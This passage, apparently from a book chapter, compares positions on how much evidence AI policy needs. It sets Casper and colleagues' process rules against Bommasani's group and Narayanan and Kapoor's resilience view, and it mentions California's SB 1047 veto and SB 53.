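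The six steps don't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and they can't be applied to risks nobody has thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They also require more work than most evaluators do. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with what was already available.

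### How much evidence policy needs

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, argues that policies that commit governments heavily should rest on strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can stop governments from collecting that evidence. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on a release, from *process* rules, which govern how developers go about it, such as a requirement to report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence.

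They list 15 process rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one. They answer the objection that the rules would be a burden by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They admit that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but see nothing wrong with that if the evidence persuades people.

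Casper and colleagues' main historical example is tobacco, where the industry spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to distrust companies that ask for more evidence, but a weaker argument for acting before any harm has occurred, because by the 1960s smoking had already killed enough people for researchers to measure the effect. Damage to the ozone layer is a closer match. The paper quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on how scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and how the prediction led people to look for it.

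Casper and colleagues also accuse the 2024 article of hiding conflicts of interest. They found that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties, and that a later note said only that several had unlisted affiliations. Bommasani's group listed such ties individually in a 2025 statement, and also recommended tests before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harm and legal protection for outside researchers. The two groups now largely agree on process rules.

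California has followed a similar path. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that policy must be based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object more fundamentally to basing policy on estimates of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They say that AI risk has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The wide range of forecasts for an epidemic supports their point about disagreement. But if they mean that such estimates are useless, they go too far, because some of the inputs, such as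 how often novices succeed in a laboratory, can be measured.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and more research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the term to catastrophes in which an AI system pursues goals of its own. They consider the danger from biological weapons real, but no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is available online. This argument depends on AI providing little beyond that information, an open question that the laboratory trials are trying to answer.

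They favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit damage whatever its source. Examples include better defences for hospitals' computer systems and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. These measures would help even if AI turned out to add nothing to the risk, so a government can adopt them without first settling the argument about probabilities. Casper and colleagues' process rules have a similar advantage.

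The argument continued in 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was spreading slowly through the economy but thought its risks could justify preventing companies from selling dangerous products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before using AI. The risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They expect the transition to be painful for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences.

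They still oppose restrictions on releases in most cases. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction gains little time unless the government also controls open models, which requires it to keep expanding its powers. They don't rule out precaution but want a stronger justification for it, especially if it burdens people other than the attackers. However, a few months could be valuable if defenders use them to fix the flaws a new model can find.

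AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the framework more broadly. It disputes that speculative risks can be set aside as a category, and that governments shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. The calculations in this chapter support part of that objection, because a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year will probably not seem immediate until it happens.

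The main positions differ less on disclosure than on restricting releases:

| Position | Evidence needed for disclosure rules | Evidence needed to restrict releases |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | None of a specific harm; uncertainty is itself a reason | A careful comparison of costs and benefits |
| Bommasani's group | Existing gaps in knowledge are enough | Strong evidence, with a focus on marginal risk |
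| Narayanan and Kapoor | Existing gaps in knowledge are enough | A strong justification, and no less restrictive way to reduce the risk |

Bommasani's group suggests that people who disagree about the probabilities could agree in advance on what a government should do if particular evidence appears. For this to work, researchers must be able to observe the evidence before a catastrophe, so the government could not wait for the first epidemic. It could act, for example, if 25% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks in a trial, compared with 5% of those without it.
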